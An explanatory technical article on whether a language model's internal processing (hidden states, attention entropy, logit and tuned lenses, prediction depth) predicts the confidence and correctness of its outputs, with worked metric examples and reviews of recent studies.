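# How a language model's internal processing relates to the confidence of its output

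## What do confidence and internal processing mean here?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single letter. It then picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The model computes the probabilities by passing the input through its layers, usually a few dozen blocks of arithmetic that each slightly revise long lists of numbers.

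Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can read both those intermediate numbers and the final probabilities. In the simplest sense, a model's confidence is how sharply the final probabilities concentrate on one token. Researchers ask whether the intermediate numbers predict that concentration, and whether they predict anything beyond it. People use confidence to decide when to trust an answer, when to pass it to a human and when the model should decline to answer (abstention). Confident wrong answers undermine all three uses, and much of the interest in internal processing comes from the hope of using it to detect such answers.

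### One question through the network

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) examines how models answer multiple-choice questions. Its easiest test item, shortened here to three options, reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by the options A. yellow, B. grey and C. blue, and then "The correct answer is:". The model has to answer with a letter.

The model splits this prompt into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, typically a few thousand numbers long. From here on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. No layer overwrites it. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

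$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. That vector is a hidden state.

Of the two additions, only attention's brings in information from other positions. Attention scores how well the current position matches itself and each earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) uses only the vector at the current position. It multiplies that vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix. Because attention doesn't use later positions, only the final position, the colon after "is", has access to the whole question, so the letter has to come from there.

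Wiegreffe and colleagues located this in Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. They ran the same question twice, once with the right option at A and once at B. During the A run, they replaced the last position's hidden state at one layer with the state from the B run. Swaps well below layer 24 left the answer at A, but a swap at layer 24 changed it to B. The team traced this effect to a single attention head. Layers 26 and 29 then did the most to raise the chosen letter's score. So in this model the choice comes about three quarters of the way through the layers, and a good part of the confidence in it comes afterwards. The team analysed only questions the model got right, and the model may process the ones it gets wrong differently.

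After the last layer the model normalises the vector. In the simplest common version, which *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives under the name RMSnorm, that means dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and rescaling each entry by a learned factor. The result meets the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, its logit, which is high when the hidden state points in that token's direction. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

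$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L)\big)$$

One run from tokens to $p$ is a forward pass. A longer answer takes many of them, one per token.

### From logits to output confidence

Suppose the corn question ends with logits of 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. Softmax raises $e$ (about 2.718) to each logit and divides by the total:

| Option | Logit | $e^{\text{logit}}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
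| A (yellow) | 4 | 54.60 | 0.867 |
| B (grey) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.117 |
| C (blue) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.016 |

The top probability is therefore about 0.87. Papers call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Entropy uses all three numbers:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i = 0.124 + 0.251 + 0.066 = 0.44$$

High entropy means low confidence. With three options, entropy ranges from 0, when one option has all the probability, to $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$, when each has a third of it.

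The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change them. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 lowers the top probability to 0.67 and raises the entropy to 0.83, so a model can become less confident without changing how it ranks the options. (Sampling text at a "temperature" of 2 halves the logits in this way.) Two distributions can also have the same top probability but different entropies. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have an entropy of 0.95.

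The probabilities in the table sum to one over the three letters and ignore the rest of the vocabulary. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) also restricts the softmax to the answer options, which is common in multiple-choice tests. A letter's probability can be quite different over the full vocabulary. When Wiegreffe and colleagues put three solved examples in the prompt, the chosen letter had nearly all the probability, but without the examples it did not, although accuracy was similar.

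When an answer has several tokens, their probabilities must be combined into one score. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole sequence, but longer answers then tend to score lower. Five tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give 0.59. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use the geometric mean instead, which stays at 0.9. They also found that the score depends heavily on the text before the answer. Across five open models and four question sets, the average score for the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that had produced them. A study that measures output confidence therefore needs to specify the context.

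### What else goes by the name of confidence

Three other quantities turn up in the same literature, often under the same word.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "almost certain" or "90%". The model generates this answer token by token, like any other text.

Sampling agreement is how often a model's answers match in meaning when it answers the same question several times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. For example, "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer. Researchers usually measure disagreement with semantic entropy. They group the sampled answers by meaning, commonly by testing whether two answers imply each other, and compute the entropy over the groups.

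An answer is correct if it matches the truth, which in practice means matching an answer key under some rule. The choice of rule can change the score substantially. On three of Kim and Kang's four question sets, their models scored 49% when an answer only had to contain the reference answer or be contained in it, and 39% when it had to match exactly.

These measures can differ widely on the same question without contradicting each other, as an invented example shows. Someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The first token is "Sydney" with probability 0.40, "The" with 0.35 and "It" with 0.25. Confidence in the first token is therefore low, with an entropy of 1.08 nats, nearly the maximum for three tokens. Yet all three openings lead to the same claim. Ten sampled answers all name Sydney, so semantic entropy is zero. Asked how confident it is, the model says 60%. The answer is wrong,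 because the capital is Canberra.

In real models, different measures of uncertainty can disagree. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, with two questions put to a small Qwen model. On an opinion question, the token probabilities were spread over many phrasings of a single stance. On a mathematics question, the sampled answers agreed with each other but were wrong, while the hidden state lay close to a direction that the researchers associate with uncertainty.

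Inconsistent vocabulary makes this worse. Liang and colleagues use "confidence" only for a model's belief that its answer is correct and call the spread of its predictions "uncertainty", but many other papers use the words interchangeably. It is safer to judge a study by what it predicted than by its title. Of the 159 papers in the survey, 146 test their scores against correctness. So a paper that reports an internal "confidence signal" most likely predicted whether answers were right, and may not have tested whether the signal tracks top probability.

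Some probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states, predict whether its answers will disagree with each other. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the model had written anything. The probes predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than was typical for that model and type of question. A probe can predict this correctly even when the model is consistently wrong.

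### Scoring ten answers

Most results in this field are correlations, AUROCs, ECEs or AURCs. A made-up example with ten answers is enough to show how to calculate each one. The example uses a model with 32 layers, and the internal feature is prediction depth, the layer from which the model's top option no longer changes.

| Answer | Prediction depth | Top probability | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.98 | yes |
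| 2 | 24 | 0.96 | yes |
| 3 | 21 | 0.94 | no |
| 4 | 26 | 0.92 | yes |
| 5 | 23 | 0.78 | yes |
| 6 | 22 | 0.75 | yes |
| 7 | 28 | 0.72 | no |
| 8 | 25 | 0.58 | yes |
| 9 | 30 | 0.55 | no |
| 10 | 27 | 0.52 | no |

**Correlation** measures whether two quantities move together, from −1 (one rises exactly as the other falls) through 0 to 1. Pearson's version works on the values:

$$r = \frac{\text{average of } (x-m_x)(y-m_y)}{s_x\,s_y}$$

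where $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the averages of the two quantities and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are their standard deviations, which measure how widely each one varies.

The correlation between prediction depth and top probability is −0.68, so predictions that settle later are less confident in this set. Spearman's rank correlation is −0.75. Neither uses the last column. A correlation between a feature and output confidence doesn't measure whether the answers are good.

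**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs, and top probability orders 19 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.79. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

**ECE** (expected calibration error) asks whether the scores are believable as probabilities. It sorts answers into bins by score, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size. Answers 1 to 4 average 0.95 with an accuracy of 0.75, answers 5 to 7 average 0.75 with an accuracy of 0.67, and answers 8 to 10 average 0.55 with an accuracy of 0.33. So:

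$$\text{ECE} = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.083 + 0.3 \times 0.217 = 0.17$$

This model is overconfident in every bin.

**AURC** (area under the risk–coverage curve) is the average of a model's error rates when it answers only its most confident question, then its two most confident, and so on. Here the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5, 1/6, 2/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10, and their average is 0.22. Lower is better, but even a perfect ranking of these ten would have an AURC of 0.11, because the four wrong answers are eventually included. A less accurate model has a higher lowest possible AURC, which makes AURC a poor way to compare confidence signals between models that differ in accuracy.

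If we replace the top probabilities with the same score for every answer, 0.6, which is the model's overall accuracy, all ten answers fall into one bin. The average score in that bin equals the accuracy, so ECE is zero. AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and AURC, with ties in random order, rises to 0.40. By ECE alone, this useless score is better than the top probabilities. Eusebi and colleagues also point out this problem, and they use AURC as their main measure.

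Ghosh and colleagues found a milder form of this. They used 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Recalibrated stated confidence had a better (lower) ECE than sampling agreement, 0.037 against 0.070. But stated confidence clustered near the overall accuracy, and its resolution, which measures how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall figure, was half that of sampling agreement (0.032 against 0.064). ECE also depends on the choice of bins. On the same questions, their probe had an ECE of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

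Conversely, halving every top probability in the table changes ECE to 0.215 and makes the model underconfident instead of overconfident, but leaves AUROC and AURC the same because the order doesn't change. Since such rescaling cannot change AUROC, Kim and Kang's change of context must have done more than rescale the probabilities when it raised the average AUROC of answer probability from 0.57 to 0.76.

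If we score the ten answers by prediction depth, treating earlier settling as the sign of a right answer, the score also orders 19 of the 24 pairs correctly. A paper could truthfully report that an internal feature predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.79. But top probability gives the same figure without looking inside the model, and the feature's AUROC alone doesn't show whether it adds anything.

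### What is trivial and what is open

The last step from internal processing to output confidence is already known. A fixed normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax turn the last hidden state, $h_L$, into the output distribution, which gives the exact top probability and entropy. A probe that predicts output confidence from the final layer therefore, at best, relearns part of this calculation.

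Liang and colleagues extend this into a chain. The separate contributions of the layers determine the hidden state, which determines the token probabilities, which in turn determine the probabilities of different meanings, given a rule for what counts as the same meaning. Each step loses information. Adding up the contributions loses which component contributed what, normalisation removes the length of the vector, so $h_L$ and $2h_L$ produce the same output, and grouping by meaning discards the wording. It follows from the architecture alone that the inside of the model holds information that the output lacks. But that information may be unrelated to whether the output is correct. A simple method may also be unable to extract it, which is why the survey distinguishes available information from usable information.

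The final layer predicts output confidence, but it is an open question whether something simpler or earlier does too, such as one number summarising the path of hidden states or a hidden state from a third of the way up the model. The architecture does not guarantee this. A single hidden state halfway through the model does not determine the output, because later attention layers still read from the other positions.

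It is also an open question how much internal features reveal beyond the output, especially about correctness. Eusebi and colleagues show two answers by Qwen2.5-14B to questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Both answers have a top probability of about 0.97, but one is wrong. For the wrong answer, but not the right one, the running total of the MLP contributions already pointed in its final direction within the first third of the network. This example shows that equally confident answers can come from different internal processing, but a single pair can't show that right and wrong answers reliably differ in this way.

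Liang and colleagues measured the gain more broadly by training small classifiers to predict correctness from token probabilities alone, then with hidden states added. On trivia questions, adding hidden states raised AUROC by 0.024 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from 0.884 to 0.908), but by only 0.004 for its base version and 0.005 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MMLU the gain was at most 0.004. The classifiers were small and may have missed something, but these results suggest that much of the information hidden states carry about correctness is already in the token probabilities. The gain also depends on which measure of the output is used for comparison. Top probability is only one number from a distribution over the whole vocabulary, so a feature can easily predict correctness better than it does without containing any information missing from the full distribution.

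A model writes its stated confidence, such as "90%", as more text in later forward passes, and nothing in the arithmetic ties that figure to the probability of the answer. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.135 between stated confidence and answer probability on single answers across 30 models.

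## How are internal features recorded and put on a common scale?

To test whether internal processing predicts confidence, researchers need a table with one row per question, containing internal measurements from the model, the output probabilities and the grade of the answer. Building it is mostly routine programming, but some common mistakes cause no error message and leave numbers that look normal.

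### From prompt to table

The basic tool is a hook, a small function that a researcher attaches to one part of the network. PyTorch, the programming library that most open models run in, calls the hook with the result each time that part finishes its calculation. The hook copies the result, and the forward pass continues unchanged.

Suppose a researcher is studying Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The researcher attaches a hook to each layer and runs the prompt once. Each hook records one vector per prompt token, so the researcher has to choose which token's vector to use. Eusebi and colleagues and Ghosh and colleagues both use the last prompt token, whose final hidden state produces the probabilities for the first token of the answer. When prompts of different lengths run together, the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens,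 and a script that doesn't account for this may save a filler token's state instead.

The script saves the vectors under the question's ID, along with the logits from the same forward pass, and reduces the vectors to features such as lengths or angles. The model then writes its answer, a grader marks it, and the ID links the grade to the recording. Grading errors affect every AUROC calculated from the grades. When Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand, they agreed with 195. The other five were correct mathematics answers that the software had marked wrong because of their formatting.

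To make a recording of hidden states repeatable, researchers need to specify exactly which states they saved. A reply in *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a forum thread on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists the details to include. Some software counts the token embedding (the vector looked up before the first layer) as entry 0, so "layer 10" can be off by one. The last saved state may come from before or after the final normalisation. The state that chooses a token also differs from the state at that token's own position when the finished text is run through the model again. In the replier's quick check on a small Qwen model, these two states were only moderately similar.

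### The raw signals and their size

The table below shows how much storage the recordings need for 1,000 questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The figures are for 100-token prompts, two bytes per number, and recording only at the last prompt token.

| Signal | Numbers per question | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states (embedding and 32 layers) | 33 × 4,096 | 270 MB |
| Lengths (norms) of those vectors | 33 | 0.07 MB |
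| MLP contributions | 32 × 4,096 | 262 MB |
| Attention weights (32 heads per layer) | 32 × 32 × 100 | 205 MB |
| Final logits | about 128,000 | 257 MB |

The total is about 1 GB, which fits on a laptop. Recording all 100 prompt positions raises the hidden states to 27 GB and the attention weights to about 20 GB. The number of attention weights grows with the square of the prompt length, because every position has a weight for every earlier one. With 1,000-token prompts, they would take 2 TB.

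Long answers therefore call for saving only some of the hidden states. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) saves them at five evenly spaced layers and every tenth generated token. For a 32-layer model, its formula gives layers 0, 7, 15, 23 and 31. For 1,000 answers of 200 tokens each, this reduces the storage needed for Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states from 54 GB to 0.8 GB, but it misses brief changes between sampled layers or tokens.

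### Hooks that stay on too long

A hook runs on every forward pass until someone removes it. The model runs another pass for each token it generates, so a hook left attached after the prompt keeps recording during the answer. If the hook overwrites its earlier copy, the vector labelled "last prompt token" comes from the last token of the answer. The same error occurs if the hook appends each vector to a list and a script reads the last entry.

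The damage is greatest in studies of what a model can predict about its answer in advance. A probe trained on such a file reads states from after the answer has begun, which may reflect the answer's wording, length or hedging. The probe may then score well, and the researcher may conclude that the model could predict its performance before answering.

Ghosh and colleagues found this leak in an earlier version of their own pipeline. They now start recording before the prompt and stop before the first answer token, and they have added an automatic test for the leak. Another way to test for it is to run the prompt without generating anything and check that the saved vectors match those from the full run, apart from rounding.

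Ghosh and colleagues use a probe at 0% depth as a second check. At that depth, the last prompt token is only an embedding, which the question has not yet affected. If every prompt ends with the same token, the probe should score an AUROC of about 0.5, and they reject any result outside 0.40 to 0.60. Leaked answer tokens would differ from question to question and could raise the score.

### Tools, and the limits of closed models

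Researchers can write PyTorch hooks by hand, but each model family names its parts differently. The layers of GPT-2 are under `model.transformer.h` and those of Llama under `model.model.layers`. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, compares the main open-source alternatives:

- TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code. The names are always the same, but every new architecture needs manual work, and the numbers can differ slightly from the original model's.
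- NNsight wraps the original Hugging Face model, which preserves its exact behaviour and also its naming.
- pyvene is a library for describing and running interventions on a model's internal states.
- nnterp, Dumas's own library, adds uniform names on top of NNsight.

An update to Hugging Face's Transformers library shows why the choice matters. Since version 4.54, the layers of Qwen and Llama models return an array of numbers instead of a list with that array as its first item. Old scripts still take the first item, so they now get only the data for the first prompt in the batch, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp tests the shapes of the recorded arrays whenever it loads a model, and these tests caught the problem on the first day.

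To record attention weights, researchers have to switch to a slower version of the attention code, known as "eager" attention, because the fast code doesn't keep them.

None of these tools works on a closed model from outside, because users can't attach hooks to its layers. They can measure only stated confidence, agreement between samples, properties of the text and, if the company provides them, the probabilities of a few top tokens. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), for example, derives a confidence score from sampled reasoning text alone and includes a pilot with Google's Gemini. The company that owns the weights can record any internal feature. Published findings on internal features therefore come mostly from open models, and outsiders can't check whether those findings hold for the strongest closed models.

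### Attention entropy

Attention weights sum to one, so the entropy formula from the previous section applies to them too. For one head at a position that can attend to $n$ tokens, with weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$:

$$H_{\text{attn}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln a_j$$

Attention entropy, like output entropy, ranges from 0, when all the weight is on one token, to $\ln n$, when the weight is spread evenly over $n$ tokens. A layer's attention entropy is usually the average over its heads.

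Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its weight across tokens, not how confident the model is. A head can spread its weight over many tokens that all support the same answer, or focus on a single misleading one. Its maximum possible value grows with the length of the text, so raw values from short and long texts aren't comparable.

### Reading a prediction from the middle of the network

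A lens turns an intermediate hidden state into next-token probabilities. The logit lens does so by skipping all the remaining layers and applying the model's last step directly:

$$p_\ell^{\text{logit}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The normalisation affects how confident a model appears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, gives the formula without this step. In that version, doubling the length of a hidden state doubles the gaps between its logits, so longer vectors alone make a model look more certain.

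*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but poorly for several other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. The paper also measured the lens's bias by averaging the probability it gave each token in the vocabulary over a large body of text and comparing this with the final layer's average. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two sets of averages differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens gave the tokens that the final layer rates as likely 16 to 32 times too little probability, on (geometric) average. For comparison, the final predictions of a small Pythia model differed from those of one about 75 times its size by 0.0068 bits. A middle layer can therefore look confident in a token simply because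 the lens tends to give that token too much probability, whatever the text.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The skipped layers make contributions that don't average out to zero, and different layers represent the same information in different ways. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$p_\ell^{\text{tuned}} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

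Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves $h_\ell$ unchanged. It then adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the lens's distribution is from the model's final one. The model's final output is the target, so the data needs no labels. The trained lens had much lower bias and predicted the next token better at every depth.

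Because a tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, a high top probability at layer 10 shows that the output is predictable from layer 10, not that the model has in any sense decided there. Barez and colleagues note that the tuned lens tends to skip over intermediate steps, and that neither lens shows that later layers use the information it extracts. They also describe a newer Jacobian lens, which replaces the tuned lens's trained correction with the average effect of small changes in $h_\ell$ on the final-layer states at the same and later positions. The Jacobian lens is useful for finding concepts that may appear later in the model's output, but it measures confidence in the next token less directly.

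Tuned lenses also require many parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, each matrix $A_\ell$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or nearly 17 million. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) restrict the matrix to the identity plus a low-rank correction. At their default setting, this needs about 3% as many parameters for a model of this width. With this and other efficiency measures, they trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, covering the residual stream, attention and MLPs.

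To save memory, the team can train a lens on only the model's most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. On GPT-2 Small, using 256 tokens cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB, while the KL divergence at the final layer rose only from 0.043 to 0.054. But this training ignores how much probability belongs outside the chosen tokens, so entropy over the full vocabulary may be unreliable, which makes the method risky for work on confidence. Pettyjohn and colleagues offer a variant that avoids this problem by sampling the remaining tokens.

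### A trace of four small models

*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these measures together to four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters each. The models answered TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and always chose the most probable token.

The script treats the prompt phase as step 0 and each generated token as another step. At every step, it writes one row to the trace file for the embedding and one for each layer, with measures such as attention entropy, the length of the hidden state and how far that state has moved ("drift"). It also records output entropy and top probability. A 16-layer model that generates 360 tokens produces about 6,100 rows.

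| | LLaMA-1B | Gemma-1B | DeepSeek-1.5B | Qwen-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 360 | 133 | 26 | 431 |
| Top probability | 0.817 | 0.806 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| Output entropy | 0.570 | 0.678 | 0.124 | 0.374 |
| Change, first to last fifth of answer | −0.388 | +0.489 | −0.526 | +0.255 |
| Attention entropy | 1.809 | 2.402 | 1.896 | 1.966 |
| Change, first to last fifth of answer | +0.666 | +0.568 | +0.284 | +0.715 |
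| Hidden-state length | 13.1 | 6,420 | 137 | 567 |
| Drift | 9.7 | 1,601 | 67.8 | 303 |
| Drift ÷ length | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

We calculated the last row by dividing one reported average by another; the other rows are the team's own figures. Adeseye and colleagues conclude that larger drift goes with higher output entropy, mainly because Gemma has the highest values of both. They warn that lengths aren't comparable across models, yet they compare drifts, which are in the same units as the lengths. When we divide drift by length, Gemma goes from the largest drift to the smallest and LLaMA from the smallest to the largest. The rank correlation between drift and output entropy changes from +0.4 to −0.2, though neither figure means much with only four models. It is also unclear what drift measures, because the main text describes movement from one token to the next, while the formula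 in the appendix is for movement between layers.

Attention entropy rose during the answer in all four models, which the team calls a universal trend. But later tokens have more text to attend to, so the maximum possible entropy, $\ln n$ for $n$ tokens, also rises. Dividing the entropy by this maximum, using the reported lengths, removes most of the pattern. LLaMA rises from about 0.33 to 0.36, Qwen stays at 0.37, and Gemma and DeepSeek fall from 0.60 to 0.53 and 0.56, respectively.

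These figures also probably come from a single prompt per model, rather than from the 790 questions the team reports for the benchmark. The trace includes the size of the model's cache, which stores a fixed amount of attention data for each earlier token. LLaMA's largest cache was 25.375 MB. With 16 layers, 8 key-value heads, 64 numbers per key and per value, and four bytes per number, that is exactly 406 tokens, which equals the reported prompt length of 46 plus the answer length of 360. The same calculation fits the other three models exactly. Across hundreds of questions, the longest run should be longer than the average one.

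Two researchers graded the answers, agreeing on 88% of them and settling the rest by discussion. The team compared traces and truthfulness across whole models but didn't test whether a model's right answers have different traces from its wrong ones, so its claim that truthfulness "emerges from structured entropy and attention dynamics" has little support. The study is more useful as a template for a trace file.

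### Making models comparable

Researchers usually give a layer's depth relative to the model's total number of layers, because layer 14 is the middle of a 28-layer model but not of a 36-layer one. Ghosh and colleagues, whose models have 24 to 36 layers, report all their results by percentage of depth.

The main evidence for comparing layers by relative depth comes from Wolfram and Schein (2025), *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They gave the same 2,048 web texts to 24 open models and saved the last token's hidden state at every layer. At each layer, they found the ten texts whose hidden states were most similar to each text's, then checked whether these neighbours were the same in different models. They compared neighbours because comparing the vectors directly would mean little when models' hidden states have different widths and axes. The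 neighbours matched most between layers at similar relative depths, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models.

The match is only rough. In their opening example, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, 31% of the way through the model, shares seven of ten neighbours with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, which is 48% of the way through. Not every feature lines up by depth, either. In the traces of Adeseye and colleagues, the layer with the most focused attention is at 4% of the depth in DeepSeek, 19% in LLaMA, 69% in Gemma and 89% in Qwen.

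**Scale.** Angles and ratios don't change when every vector becomes 500 times longer. The eleven path features of Eusebi and colleagues are all of this kind. Another example, from *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), divides the straight-line distance between the first and last hidden states by the length of the path between them:

$$\text{drift ratio} = \frac{\lVert h_L - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \lVert h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell \rVert}$$

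A straight path scores 1, and a path that doubles back on itself scores close to 0. Two steps of lengths 3 and 4 at right angles make a path of length 7 that ends 5 from where it started, so the score is 5/7, or about 0.71.

Such ratios remove the units but not every effect of a model's shape. If each layer added an equally long step at right angles to all the others, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{L}$, or 0.25 for 16 layers and 0.19 for 28. A deeper model would seem to take a less direct path only because it has more layers. It is therefore safer to test whether a feature separates confident from unconfident answers within each model, and then compare the results across models.

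Rank correlations suit this approach because they depend only on the order of the values. Lengths can be around 13 in one model and 6,420 in another without affecting the correlations, as long as each model's answers are ranked separately. Ranking all the answers together would mostly sort them by model.

**Prompts.** Researchers should give each model the same questions and record features at the same position, but the text around the question often has to differ. Instruction-tuned models are designed for a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking, while base models usually get plain text. A difference between a base model and its tuned version may therefore come partly from the template.

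**Training data.** Wider hidden states give a probe more numbers to fit, so it needs more training data. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) uses a standard of 350 token positions per hidden dimension, or 1.4 million for Llama 3.1 8B. The probes predict whether a token's loss (its prediction error) is higher than its output confidence and the length of its hidden state would suggest. The standard amount was too small for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, where the signal appeared only somewhere between 450 and 600 positions per dimension. Below that, probes trained from different random starting points agreed closely on a result near the weakest signal the method can detect, so their agreement did not show that they had enough data.

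That target is subtle, and an easier one may need far less data. Still, 1,000 questions with one saved state each give only 0.24 examples per dimension for Llama 3.1 8B. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so only its score on held-out questions is informative.

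## Do predictions that settle later in the network come out less confident?

It is natural to expect a hard question to need more of the network than an easy one. If it does, answers that settle late should be the less confident ones. To test this, researchers apply a lens after every layer, note the top answer and find the prediction depth, the layer from which that answer no longer changes. Four invented questions in an eight-layer model show how it works:

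| Question | Top option after layers 1 to 8 | Prediction depth | Final top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B B B B B B B | 2 | 0.95 |
| 2 | A B B C A B B B | 6 | 0.55 |
| 3 | A C C C C C C C | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | A A C C A B B B | 6 | 0.93 |

In question 2, B ranks first at layer 2 but no longer does at layer 4, so the depth is 6. Questions 1 and 2 fit the intuition and questions 3 and 4 don't, but a real model could produce all four.

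There is some reason to expect predictions that settle later to be less confident. When one option overtakes another, their logits are close, and a late change leaves few layers to build a lead. But a single layer can add a large lead. In the Olmo model that Wiegreffe and colleagues studied, the two layers that most raised the answer letter's score came after the choice was made.

### Right and wrong answers settle at similar layers

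Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, measured prediction depth in five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. They used 11 multiple-choice datasets, split into 17 test sets. Each model gave between 1,116 and 14,032 usable answers per test set. They used a tuned lens to get the probability of each option letter after each layer.

In every model, the probability of the eventual answer stayed low for many layers and then rose abruptly. It rose at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, and the distributions of prediction depth had similar peaks. After the rise, however, wrong answers had consistently lower probability. This difference in confidence, with hardly any difference in timing, is evidence against the idea that timing produces the confidence.

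The team also correlated prediction depth with whether the answer was wrong. They report in the text that 97% of the correlations were positive and 80% were below 0.3, but in the printed table of 85 correlations, 81 are positive (95%) and 58 are below 0.3 (68%). Either way, wrong answers tend to settle later, but the tendency is weak. The average correlation in the table is 0.23 and the highest is 0.48. If right and wrong answers were equally common and their depths followed bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.23 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63.

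These correlations don't directly show whether predictions that settle later are less confident, because Kim and colleagues used wrongness as a stand-in for uncertainty. A confident mistake then counts as uncertain, and a lucky guess counts as certain. Both errors can make the link between depth and output confidence look weaker than it is. In the ten invented answers from the first section, prediction depth has a correlation of −0.68 with top probability but only 0.51 with wrongness. The paper doesn't report the correlation between depth and top probability, although Kim and colleagues could have calculated it from the same recordings.

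When a prediction appears to settle also depends on the lens. The tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also describes, which can make an answer look settled too early. The logit lens has its own biases, and it may show little variation in when predictions settle. Hu (2026) used it in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* and found that tokens settle late in most of the six open models he tested.

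Kim and colleagues suggest that more competent models may adapt their processing more to uncertainty. In two of the five models, the gap in depth between right and wrong answers was significantly larger on datasets where the model scored better, and a third model was close to significance (p = 0.06). But the two largest models showed no significant trend. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that when a model scores near chance, many of its right answers are guesses, so the right and wrong groups contain similar answers and the gap shrinks.

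### Noisy images and flipping answers

Some experiments make the input harder directly, rather than using wrong answers as a stand-in for difficulty. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that take images and text whether a given object was in a photograph. They blurred the photographs or added random noise at increasing strength, tracked the probability of "yes" with a tuned lens, and counted how often the preferred answer flipped between "yes" and "no" from one layer to the next.

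Stronger noise caused more flips, for all three types. In clean photographs, less prominent objects also caused more flips, and the team reports that these objects delayed the final answer and lowered final-layer confidence. These findings are closer than Kim and colleagues' result to the intuition that predictions that settle later are less confident. Because the researchers controlled the noise, we can also conclude that degrading the input makes the trajectory less stable.

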